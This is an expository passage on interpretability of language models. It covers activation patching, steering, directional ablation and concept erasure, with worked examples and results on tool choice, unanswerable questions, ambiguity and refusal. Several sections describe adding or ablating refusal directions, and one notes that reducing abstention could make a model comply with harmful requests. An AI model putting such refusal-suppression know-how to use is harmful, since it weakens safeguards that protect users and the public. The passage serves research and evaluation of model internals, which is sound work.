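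The change in recovery between layers is more informative. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used pairs of requests that needed different tools. Patching the whole last-token state in Qwen 3 4B recovered 14% of the logit difference at layer 21, 69% at layer 23 and 100% at the final layer, 35. Most of the relevant information therefore reached the last token between layers 21 and 23. These results do not show where the model computed that information, because attention may have copied it from an earlier token.

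Patching the output of a single component shows what that component adds. At the last token in Qwen 3 4B, replacing the attention output of layer 24 recovered 0.41 of the difference, while replacing that of the last layer recovered 0.02. Replacing the output of the last MLP recovered −0.24, because that MLP tends to lower the score of whichever tool the model is about to name. The last layer thus contributed little to the choice, although replacing its complete hidden state recovered the full difference.

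The same problem can occur at the start of the network. Replacing the first layer's attention output at every differing token of the request recovered 0.99 in Qwen 3 4B. Wu and colleagues point out that this patch nearly replaces one request with the other, so it cannot locate the choice either. Request-patching is less prone to this problem because it tests for an answer that neither prompt would produce on its own.

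### Patching along one direction

Whole-state patching moves everything the state contains, including topic and wording. To test a direction w of length one, a researcher replaces only the component along it. If h_A is the stored state and h_B the one in the run to be changed, the new state is

h_B + (w·h_A − w·h_B)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8), h_A = (5, 3) and h_B = (1, 1), the projection scores are 5.4 and 1.4. The patch adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to h_B, which gives (3.4, 4.2). This vector has the same projection score as h_A and differs from h_B only along w.

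Let Δ be the difference h_A − h_B, and let g be the gradient, a vector that states how much the logit difference rises per unit increase in each entry of the hidden state. For small changes, the effect of the patch is approximately

(w·Δ)(w·g)

The first factor measures how much the two prompts differ along w, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to w. A patch along w has an effect only if both factors are nonzero. The effect of patching the whole state is approximately g·Δ.

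Wu and colleagues patched along the difference between the average states for two tools, computed from other requests. At layer 24 of Qwen 3 4B, patching the full difference recovered 70% of the logit difference. Patching only the component along the direction recovered 52%, and patching the rest of the difference recovered 24%. A patch of the same length along a random direction recovered less than 1%. At the 29 layers across five models where the full patch recovered at least 20%, the component along the direction had 30 to 84% of the full patch's effect, and the remainder had 17 to 49%. The direction therefore carries a good part of the difference between tools, but the model also uses information outside it.

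A patch may fail only because the prompts do not differ along the direction. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied multiple-choice questions such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" They trained a probe to detect, at the end of each option, whether that option was correct. They then gave the correct option a different letter and patched along the probe's direction. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, inserting each state at the option with the same letter gave a recovery of 0.87, while inserting it at the option with the same content gave −0.01. The second result is probably uninformative because "white" is correct in both prompts, so the states at that option should already have had similar projection scores.

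One of the clearest results about a single direction concerns whether a model answers from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", and asked where Paris is. In the prompt, they also told the model whether to follow the statement or its prior knowledge. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral v0.3 and Gemma 2 followed this instruction with 85 to 95% accuracy.

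The researchers narrowed down the layers that mattered and then found, in a single layer of each model, a one-dimensional subspace (the line along a direction) that encodes which source the model follows. Moving the hidden state along this line switched the model's answer between "England" and "France". The same line also worked in the instruction-tuned and base versions that had not been fine-tuned on the task, so the fine-tuning probably did not create it. Models that performed better on the task also separated the two kinds of answer more clearly along the line. One direction can therefore control the choice, but other parts of the hidden state may also influence it.

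### A pathway that is normally inactive

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can change the answer even if the model does not normally use that direction. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is 0 for answerable questions and 1 for unanswerable ones, but it is causally disconnected, meaning that no later layer uses it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every question but would make the model abstain if it increased.

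Patching the whole state from an unanswerable question into an answerable one changes (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the answer stays the same. Patching either entry alone also has no effect. But patching along the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), can change the answer. The two questions have projection scores of 0.71 and 0, so the patch adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) and gives (0.5, 0.5). The second entry has risen to 0.5, a value that no question produces, and the model may abstain. The scores differ because of the first entry, but the patch affects the answer through the second. In the approximation above, Δ is (1, 0) and g is (0, 1), so the whole-state effect g·Δ is 0, while the effect of the diagonal patch, (w·Δ)(w·g), is 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5.

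Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to find the other name. Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. If patching transfers this signal but not the names, the later heads should attend to the wrong position and the model should answer "John".

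They found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen change in the output. They trained one direction on the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which the earlier work had not found to matter for this task, and another on the residual stream just after that layer. In the table, a 100% drop in the logit difference means the two names are equally likely on average after patching.

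| Patched at the last token | Drop in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that three key later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

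The MLP direction behaved much like the diagonal in the example. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by almost half, but patching the whole activation slightly increased that preference. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero also eliminated most of the effect. This part cannot influence the answer on its own, but it varied strongly with the order of the names. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in the corresponding test.

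MLPs are especially prone to this problem because their output matrices discard much of their activations. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. The residual stream is safer because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position must pass through it. Makelov and colleagues recommend training directions in the residual stream and checking them with evidence beyond the change in the model's output.

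### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, such directions reflect how networks represent information, and a good method should find them. Natural inputs vary in many dimensions, and there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore.

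They support this with a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. Only the third entry both varies with x and affects the output. Patching that entry from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the disconnected first entry with the dormant second entry, gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues call the third entry's direction faithful and the mixed direction illusory.

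Wu and colleagues split the faithful direction (0, 0, 1) into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they patched with the first part alone, the output rose only from 1 to 1.8. The faithful direction would therefore also count as illusory by this test.

However, the patching formula requires a direction of length one, and the vector used in this calculation, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of about 0.45. When the vector is rescaled to (0, 0.89, 0.45), the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because the output reads only one direction and the readable part of both vectors lies along it. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test separates faithful directions from illusory ones. In GPT-2, the output matrix reads 768 dimensions, so the test can give different results for different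 directions.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the small network depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden state puts the illusory direction in the place of the third entry. Their argument about GPT-2 assumes that MLPs and attention heads are separate parts with different functions, and a rotation that mixed these parts would weaken that argument.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also object to measuring success by the logit difference, because it can fall by about half without changing the answer, as when a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025. They therefore interpret the 4.2% of switched answers as a failure to find anything in the MLP. In their own replication, patching switched about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so the two groups largely agree on the measurements. Makelov and colleagues argue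 that models often spread a task over several components, and that three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

The reply also objects to an experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that produces only one answer. This criticism is fair, but it does not apply to their experiment with Mary and John, where they tested on new names, places and sentence templates.

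Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is the best evidence that the MLP directions are illusory, because a random layer has not learned anything about the order of names. A moderate effect from a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that the MLP represents the attribute.

### When a direction has more effect than the whole state

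Patching the trained direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain that if one splits the difference between two states into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

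In their example, Δ is (1, 0) and g is (1, 1). Patching the whole difference has an effect of 1, as does patching along Δ. The direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect because it also changes the second entry, which was the same in both prompts, and not because it isolates the attribute better. If g is (0, 1), the case Makelov and colleagues described, patching the whole difference has an effect of 0, but patching along the direction halfway between Δ and g has an effect of 0.5.

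Training a direction for the largest possible effect favours such mixtures. At the last state before the output, if all pairs of prompts share one readout direction, the largest effect relative to the whole state is approximately

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the average Δ and g. The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. On film reviews, a DAS direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by training DAS to match the effect of the whole prompt instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

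Whole-state patching at the same location is the recommended reference for any trained direction because it involves no training. However, if a state contains two signals that the model uses but that cancel each other, patching the whole state will show no effect. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely for their MLP, since the exact cancellation would have to occur in many layers. When the patch covers only some token positions, its effect can also be larger than the effect of changing the whole prompt. In Pythia-410M, patching two words of a review at layers 14 and 15 had about 120% of the whole-prompt effect.

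The measured effect of patching along a difference in means is less likely to be inflated than that of patching along a DAS direction, because researchers compute the difference in means without using the model's output. If the hidden states of the two prompts differ along the same line in every pair, the difference in means also lies along that line, and patching along it has the same effect as patching the whole state. But a researcher who tries many layers and token positions and keeps the direction with the largest patching effect has also selected the direction for its effect, and needs to measure that effect again on new questions.

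## Testing causal effects by adding or removing a direction

In activation patching, the new value of a hidden state comes from a run on another prompt. A researcher can also move the hidden state along a direction, without a second prompt. This works for any question and for replies of any length. But the researcher has to choose the size of the change and rule out the possibility that any change of that size would have had the same effect.

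### Steering, ablation and erasure

Steering adds a multiple of a unit direction w to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + αw

The number α is the dose. Because w has length one, the projection score changes by exactly α. Directional ablation instead removes whatever component the hidden state has along w:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

The projection score is then 0 for every question.

In the earlier example, answerable questions had the mean (1, 0), unanswerable ones had the mean (4, 4), and w was (0.6, 0.8). Without centring, these means score 0.6 and 5.6, and the midpoint scores 3.1. The new question at (5, 2) scores 4.6, so it falls on the unanswerable side.

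| Intervention | New hidden state | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 2) | 4.6 |
| Steering with dose −2 | (3.8, 0.4) | 2.6 |
| Ablation | (2.24, −1.68) | 0 |
| Moving the score to the midpoint | (4.1, 0.8) | 3.1 |
| Linear concept erasure | (3.27, −0.31) | 1.7 |

Ablation here sets the question's score to 0, which is below the average for answerable questions, so it does not make the question neutral. Subtracting (w·h − 3.1)w instead of (w·h)w would set every question's score to 3.1, the midpoint between the groups.

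Steering shifts the activations for all questions by the same amount, so the differences between them remain, while ablation removes the differences along w. Ablation therefore tests whether the model's answers depend on those differences, and steering tests whether a shift along w is enough to change the answer. Later layers can restore the component along w after ablation, so researchers often ablate at every layer and token position.

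Linear concept erasure aims to prevent any linear probe from reading an attribute. Belrose and colleagues showed that this requires the two groups to have equal means. Ablating the difference in means makes them equal in the layer where the researcher computed it. In the earlier example, both means move to (0.64, −0.48). Ablating another direction may leave the means unequal. For example, removing the component along (3, 1), the direction of the best classifier, leaves them differing by (−0.9, 2.7).

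Belrose and colleagues also derived the change that equalises the means while moving the hidden states as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no attribute it is

h′ = h − [(Σ⁻¹d)·(h − μ) / (Σ⁻¹d)·d] d

where d is the difference in means, Σ is the within-group covariance matrix and μ is the overall mean. The discriminant Σ⁻¹d determines how much to remove, and the removal itself is along d. With the variances of 1 and 4 from the earlier example and groups of equal size, both means move to (2.5, 2). A non-linear probe might still recover the attribute, and later layers might compute it again from what remains.

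### Layer, tokens and dose

Most studies add the vector near the middle of the network, but they differ in which tokens they change. Some change a single post-instruction token. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, steered only the tokens after the prompt, while Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, steered every token of the prompt and the reply. Steering every token keeps the vector present throughout a long reply, but it also changes tokens at which the model may not represent the attribute. Because of these differences, the same dose is not the same intervention across studies.

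Because hidden states tend to get longer with depth, the same α is also a relatively weaker intervention in later layers. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore scales the dose for each token:

h′ = h + α‖h‖w

Here α is a fraction of the hidden state's length, and the paper tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Steering with raw vectors can produce a false trend across model sizes. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With raw vectors and a fixed coefficient and layer, steering seemed to work better in larger models. But the raw vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the hidden state's length, with no clear relation to model size. The trend disappeared when the researchers corrected any one of three choices: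 the units of the dose, the measure of success, or the fixed layer and dose. When doses were set relative to the hidden state's length, the effect peaked at a low to intermediate dose, then fell as stronger steering degraded the output. If a study reports only one dose, that dose could be on either side of the peak.

Relative doses are still not fully comparable between models. Lim and colleagues searched for the smallest dose that made each of three models abstain at close to the highest rate it could reach without giving too many invalid replies. This dose was 65% of the median hidden state's length in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, but only 5% in Gemma 3 12B. One possible reason is that a few very large entries account for most of the length of Gemma's hidden states. The same problem can arise between layers of one model. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), where the force of a coefficient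 grows with the length of the hidden state, the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24 of a small model as at layer 22, and the text became incoherent.

Researchers can instead fix how much the intervention changes the model's predictions on unrelated text. Luo and colleagues measured this change with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. They adjusted the length of each vector until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported both this divergence and the relative length.

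### Controls

The useful comparison is with random directions of equal length, which show what a disturbance of that size does on its own. In GPT-2 Small, *CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) found that random and perpendicular vectors had almost no effect on the model's choice between two replies, while the steering vector changed it steadily as the dose rose. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high doses, but the intended directions had much larger effects.

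Outperforming random directions is a fairly weak test, because nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the steering vector. It mostly rules out the possibility that the effect comes from disturbing the activations in general. Luo and colleagues used a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes, and measured its effect on the difference between two answers' logits. They also compared it with two more demanding kinds of control. One kind was random mixtures of the eight directions along which the activations varied most. For the other, they used the same pairs of examples as for the real vector but flipped the sign of each pair's difference at random, as Noël did for probes.

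| Vector | Effect | Spread of cosine similarity with the real vector (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Real vector | 4.23 | – |
| Random directions | 2.35 (95th percentile) | 0.01 |
| Mixtures of the main directions | 3.84 (95th percentile) | 0.34 |
| Pairs with random signs | 4.12 (95th percentile) | 0.58 |

Only 4 of the 320 sign-flipped vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all four were nearly copies of it, with cosine similarities of at least 0.80. If each pair's difference lies mostly along the average difference, the sum still lies mostly along that line after random sign flips, though it may be shorter or reversed. Rescaling it to the usual length then restores much of the original vector or its reverse. Adding more pairs does not help, because the component along the line and the total length shrink at the same rate. Researchers who use this control should therefore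 also report the cosine similarities.

Averages over sign-flipped vectors can be misleading. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) compared steering vectors for seven behaviours with random, sign-flipped and divergence-matched controls in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average effect of each kind of control was close to zero, but the sign-flipped average would be close to zero even if many of those vectors had strong effects, because the effects of vectors close to the original and vectors close to its reverse cancel out.

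Reversing the sign of the dose should reverse the effect, as it did for Luo and colleagues, whose reversed vector had an effect of −3.90. Raj's vector for hallucination had opposite effects with opposite signs on multiple-choice questions, but not on free-form replies. Another model rated hallucination in these replies on a scale from 0 to 4, giving 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with either sign. When both signs change behaviour the same way, the vector is probably disturbing the model rather than controlling the attribute.

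Researchers also need to test questions with and without the attribute. Itai and colleagues separately reported the abstention rate on questions that call for abstention and the over-abstention rate on questions that do not. This helped with harmful requests, because Qwen3-4B already refused all of them, so steering could raise only the over-abstention rate. Random vectors changed neither rate. Directions from questions that shared a template had larger effects than directions of the same length from unrelated datasets, probably because part of the length of the unrelated-dataset directions comes from differences in topic and format.

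Strong steering can also produce broken text that a judge mistakes for an abstention. Itai and colleagues flagged settings in which more than 10% of replies collapsed, for example into repetition. Lim and colleagues counted invalid replies as failures to abstain. They also had their judge record separately whether a reply abstained and whether it attempted an answer, because steered replies often rejected a question's premise but still gave an answer.

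An intervention can damage other abilities even if the model's text stays fluent. For each behaviour and sign, Raj chose the dose with the largest effect among those whose estimated drop in scores on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense stayed within a limit. On new questions, the effects on behaviour were almost unchanged, but the interventions often failed to meet the limit. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 interventions still had a clear effect and met the limit, compared with 40 of 55 for a limit of three points. This is partly due to statistical uncertainty, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit.

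The interventions with the three-point limit reduced accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points on GSM8K, which was not used to choose the dose. The test used only 64 questions, and 42 of the 56 individual results were compatible with no change. Still, the average suggests that a steering vector can damage abilities that the researcher did not check when choosing the dose.

### A direction for unanswerable questions

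*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) applied steering to questions that come with a passage of text. A question counted as unanswerable if the passage did not contain the answer, even if the model might know it from training. In one example, the question is what came after Early Gothic, but the passage describes Norman architecture as coming before it.

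Lavi and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT with four datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about Wikipedia passages, including unanswerable ones that look answerable. RepLiQA uses documents written for the dataset about topics that are not on the web, so models cannot answer from memory. Natural Questions (NQ) contains questions from real users, and MuSiQue contains questions that require several facts. For the last two, earlier researchers had made questions unanswerable by replacing the right paragraph with a similar one. From each dataset, they took 1,200 examples for computing directions, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, half of them unanswerable. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

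They computed the difference in means between unanswerable and answerable questions at every layer and post-instruction token. To choose among these candidates, they added each one to the hidden states at its own layer and token while the model processed the validation examples. They then measured the probability p that the reply would start with "un", the first token of "unanswerable" in both models. The selection score was the average of

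log(p / (1 − p))

In Llama, the selected direction came from the last token at layer 16 of 32 for all four datasets. In Gemma, it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48, at the last token for three datasets and the fourth-to-last token for MuSiQue.

To classify new questions, Lavi and colleagues projected the hidden state onto the chosen direction and used the validation examples to set a cut-off. They compared this method with a logistic regression classifier trained on hidden states. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a method detects, and the F1 score also penalises false alarms. The table averages the results they report for each pair of datasets. The first number in each cell is for Llama and the second is for Gemma.

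| Method | Recall, same dataset | Recall, other datasets | F1, same dataset | F1, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 87% / 86% | 56% / 57% | 87% / 88% | 66% / 69% |
| Direction | 84% / 82% | 72% / 78% | 84% / 82% | 69% / 73% |
| Direction with a new cut-off for each dataset | – | 82% / 78% | – | 82% / 79% |

Lavi and colleagues report that, on unseen datasets, recall fell by an average of 7.4 percentage points for the direction and 30.2 for the classifier. Recall exaggerates the difference because a method can reach high recall by labelling nearly every question unanswerable. When they applied Llama's SQuAD direction and cut-off to MuSiQue, they detected 97.9% of the unanswerable questions but recognised only 16.4% of the answerable ones. The direction's F1 score on unseen datasets was only about three to four points higher than the classifier's.

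New cut-offs removed most of this problem, which shows that the direction itself transfers well. But they require labelled examples from each new dataset, and the classifier did not get the same adjustment, though its cut-off may have been wrong too. Comparing AUROCs would show whether the direction ranks unfamiliar questions better than the classifier does.

The directions also worked to some extent on questions without a passage. With new cut-offs, their F1 scores were 71 to 79% on SelfAware, which includes questions about matters of opinion and unsolved scientific problems, but only 59 to 62% on CREPE, where questions contain false assumptions. Lavi and colleagues also checked 100 misclassified examples from SQuAD and NQ and found that 26 were labeled incorrectly in the datasets.

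The direction does more than predict whether the model will abstain. It detected 96% of unanswerable RepLiQA questions, but Llama abstained on only 42%, so many of the questions it detected were ones Llama answered. The direction might still be measuring a tendency to abstain that was too weak to change the reply.

### Why both kinds of question move together

For the steering experiment, Lavi and colleagues scaled the chosen direction to length one, multiplied it by values from −2 to 2, and added it at the layer and token it came from. Another language model classified whether each reply abstained, and its labels matched human labels on all 50 replies they checked. The table gives averages over both models and all four datasets.

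| Dose | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The direction clearly affects whether the models abstain. But at dose 2 they abstained on nearly every question, even when the passage contained the answer, so this dose would be useless for making a model more reliable.

The direction could still represent answerability even though the model abstains on nearly every question, because steering adds the same vector to all of them. In the two-dimensional example, a dose of 5 moves the answerable mean from (1, 0) to (4, 4) and the unanswerable mean from (4, 4) to (7, 8). If the model abstains whenever the score is above the midpoint, it will now abstain on both. A vector that merely promotes the word "unanswerable" would also produce near-total abstention, so this result is not enough to distinguish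 the two explanations.

The selection score makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. It averages over answerable and unanswerable questions and increases with the probability of "un", so a candidate that makes the model abstain on everything scores higher than one that doesn't affect its responses to answerable questions. Every candidate was a difference between the means for answerable and unanswerable questions, but the procedure chose the one that most increased the probability of "un". Lavi and colleagues also added the candidates at their original lengths during selection, which favours layers where the difference between the means is large.

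The abstention rates also come from the validation examples used to choose the direction. This probably inflates the rates a little, but it could hardly account for a change from 2.0% to 95.2%. The classification results are less exposed to these problems, because they come from separate test questions and the selection score did not reward separating the groups.

A different selection rule can guard against some of this. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) chose refusal vectors that induced refusal on harmless requests when added and suppressed it on harmful requests when subtracted. They also required that ablating the vector barely change the model's predictions on harmless requests, and they excluded the last fifth of the layers.

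Lavi and colleagues report no random-direction control, and they don't give the length of the hidden states, so a dose of 2 is hard to interpret. Lim and colleagues added several of the missing controls: they stated the dose relative to the hidden states, included a random direction, and used separate questions for computing the direction, choosing the dose and measuring the result. They tested only answerable questions that the model answered without steering. A direction combined from three datasets made the models abstain on 78 to 100% of such questions from those datasets, and on 88 to 93% of those from TriviaQA, which was not used to compute the direction.

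Their models produced more than a fixed word. According to one passage, a network had installed a particular kind of link in February 1999, and the question was what the network installed that year. After steering with the SQuAD direction, the model's answer was that the text had no information about the network installing such links in 1999. Steering may have made the fact unavailable to the model, or it may only have produced the opening of a denial, which the model then completed consistently.

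A reversed task, like the one Zhao and colleagues used for harmfulness, could test whether a vector makes the question seem unanswerable to the model or only promotes abstention. The researcher would ask whether the answer is missing from the passage and tell the model to reply "Yes" if so. Adding the vector should produce "Yes" only in the first case.

### How a steering vector acts through later layers

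Cheng and colleagues (April 2026) traced how the effect of a refusal vector reaches the output in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They added or subtracted the vector at every token of the prompt and the reply.

Their method extends activation patching. They treated the steered run as the clean run and an unsteered run on the same text as the corrupted one, so every difference between the two came from the vector. They estimated how much patching each connection from one component's output to a later component's input would change the logit difference between the two runs' most likely next tokens. Because the models have thousands of connections, they estimated these effects from gradients, averaged over ten steering strengths up to the full one, instead of patching each connection separately. They repeated this at every position in the reply where the two runs' most likely tokens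 differed.

They then steered the models while holding all but the most important connections at their unsteered values. Between 8 and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logit difference. The remaining connections recovered almost none of it on their own.

An attention head uses queries and keys to compute how much weight to give each token, and values to compute what to copy from it. Cheng and colleagues blocked different parts of this process and measured how much this reduced steering's ability to induce and suppress refusals.

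| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| All changes to the attention weights | 8.83% |
| All changes to the attention values | 64.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on the attention values | 47.00% |
| Only the vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 45.17% |

The losses overlap, so they do not add up to 100%. The vector acts mainly by changing what attention heads copy and what the MLPs receive, and hardly at all by changing where the heads attend.

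This is partly a consequence of adding the same vector at every token. Suppose a head gives token j the weight aⱼ and multiplies its hidden state hⱼ by a matrix W. Leaving out normalisation, its output after steering is

Σ aⱼW(hⱼ + αw) = Σ aⱼWhⱼ + αWw

because the weights add up to 1. The vector contributes αWw to the output wherever the head attends. If the researcher steers a single token, as Lavi and colleagues did, the contribution to later tokens is aⱼαWw, which does depend on the attention weight. The figure of 8.83% may therefore not hold for their method. It may not hold for other attributes either, since Ferrando and colleagues found that the direction for unknown names disrupts attention to the name.

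The vectors Ww can be easier to interpret than the steering vector. Cheng and colleagues compared them with the model's output vocabulary, and for one head in layer 16 of Gemma, the best matches included "prohibition" and "forbidding". A refusal vector they trained on examples of the desired replies matched no meaningful words directly, but several heads transformed it into vectors that matched words about refusal or harm.

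In Gemma and Llama, the difference-in-means vector and two trained vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, yet the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. Connections found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they work in different ways.

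These experiments trace the effects of an added vector. The researchers would have to compare unsteered runs on harmful and harmless requests to find out whether ordinary refusals use the same connections.

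## Whether ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm share a direction

A model may decline to answer because a question is unclear, because it lacks the necessary facts, or because an answer would do harm. Each reason could have its own direction and affect the reply separately, or all three could contribute to one signal for declining. If the signal is shared, a steering vector meant to make the model abstain less often on ordinary questions could also make it comply with harmful requests.

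### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues began this line of work in 2024 by studying missing knowledge. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and labelled each one as known or unknown by how well Gemma 2 completed facts about it. Some of these labels may be wrong because the model guessed correctly.

They then passed the hidden state at the last token of each name through a sparse autoencoder and gave each latent a score for unknown names:

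s = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

Ferrando and colleagues computed s separately for the four types of name and ranked the latents by their lowest score, so a latent that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. This procedure selected one latent for unknown names and, with the subtraction reversed, one for known names. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines both and places them in layers 15 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, respectively. Ferrando and colleagues also checked the unknown-name latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the latents were more active on these titles.

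To test the effect on abstention, they asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction at the last token of the name and at the post-instruction tokens made the model abstain on nearly all of them. Adding the known-name direction made it abstain slightly less often. The added vector had a length of 400 to 550, about twice that of the hidden state. If the two are perpendicular, their sum is √5 ≈ 2.2 times as long as the original hidden state and points 63 degrees away from it. Later layers normalise their input, so they receive the original content at less than half its usual strength.

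A change this large could stop a model from answering for reasons unrelated to the name. Ferrando and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment that didn't require choosing the size of a change. They edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model then abstained much less often. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

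In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-name direction at a famous name made the fact-copying heads in layers 18 and 20 attend less to the name, while adding the known-name direction made them attend more. The model may therefore abstain because it fails to retrieve the fact, without any general signal for declining. This mechanism would be specific to missing knowledge, since a model can refuse to explain how to make a bomb whether or not it can retrieve the instructions.

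### Ambiguity in one to three neurons

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) used two datasets that pair ambiguous questions with clearer versions. For example, AmbigQA pairs "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" with a version that specifies the NBA game. In SituatedQA, the clearer version adds a time or place.

They averaged the hidden states in layer 14 over all tokens of the prompt and trained logistic probes on 400 questions of each kind. On new questions, the probes were 91 to 97% accurate. The researchers then ranked the entries of the hidden state, which they call neurons, by the size of their probe weights, and added noise to the top ones. Adding noise to one entry in Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, or to three in Llama 3.1 8B, was enough to reduce accuracy sharply. In each model, the same entries ranked highest for both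 datasets.

To get a steering vector, they pooled clear questions with ambiguous ones on which the model had abstained, and computed the direction along which the hidden states varied most. They added either the full vector or only its values at the ambiguity neurons. The table shows how often the models then abstained on 500 ambiguous questions that they had answered directly before.

| Model | Ambiguity neurons | AmbigQA, neurons only / full vector | SituatedQA, neurons only / full vector |
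|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18.0% / 68.8% | 23.8% / 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 52.0% / 62.8% | 50.4% / 93.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 13.2% / 53.6% | 11.6% / 56.8% |

A handful of entries can thus change whether a model abstains, although in Mistral and Gemma the full vector has a much larger effect.

It is less clear that these neurons encode ambiguity. A clear question is usually the ambiguous one with a qualifier added, so it is longer, and averaging over tokens can turn this difference in length into a difference in average activation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models have huge values in a few fixed entries of the hidden state, always at the first token and in some models at a few other tokens. If such an entry is 300 at the first token and close to 0 elsewhere, its average is about 30 over a 10-token question and 20 over a 15-token question,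 so the average depends almost entirely on length. In one model from that study, the entries are 2070 and 3398, and Mistral 7B's ambiguity neuron is also entry 2070.

Length could also explain why the probes reached nearly full accuracy before layer 5, which is early for a model to have detected that a question has two meanings. The steering results do not rule this out, because changing an entry with such extreme values may disturb the model in other ways. A probe trained on the last token of questions of equal length would be a better test.

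### Templates in which one slot changes

In November 2026, Itai and colleagues used a single method to compare all three reasons for abstaining. They had another language model, Kimi K3, turn existing questions into templates and fill one or occasionally two slots so that the model being tested should answer one version and decline the other.

| Reason to abstain | Template | Version to answer | Version to decline |
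|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the [qualifier] film *Casino Royale* come out? | "2006" | No qualifier |
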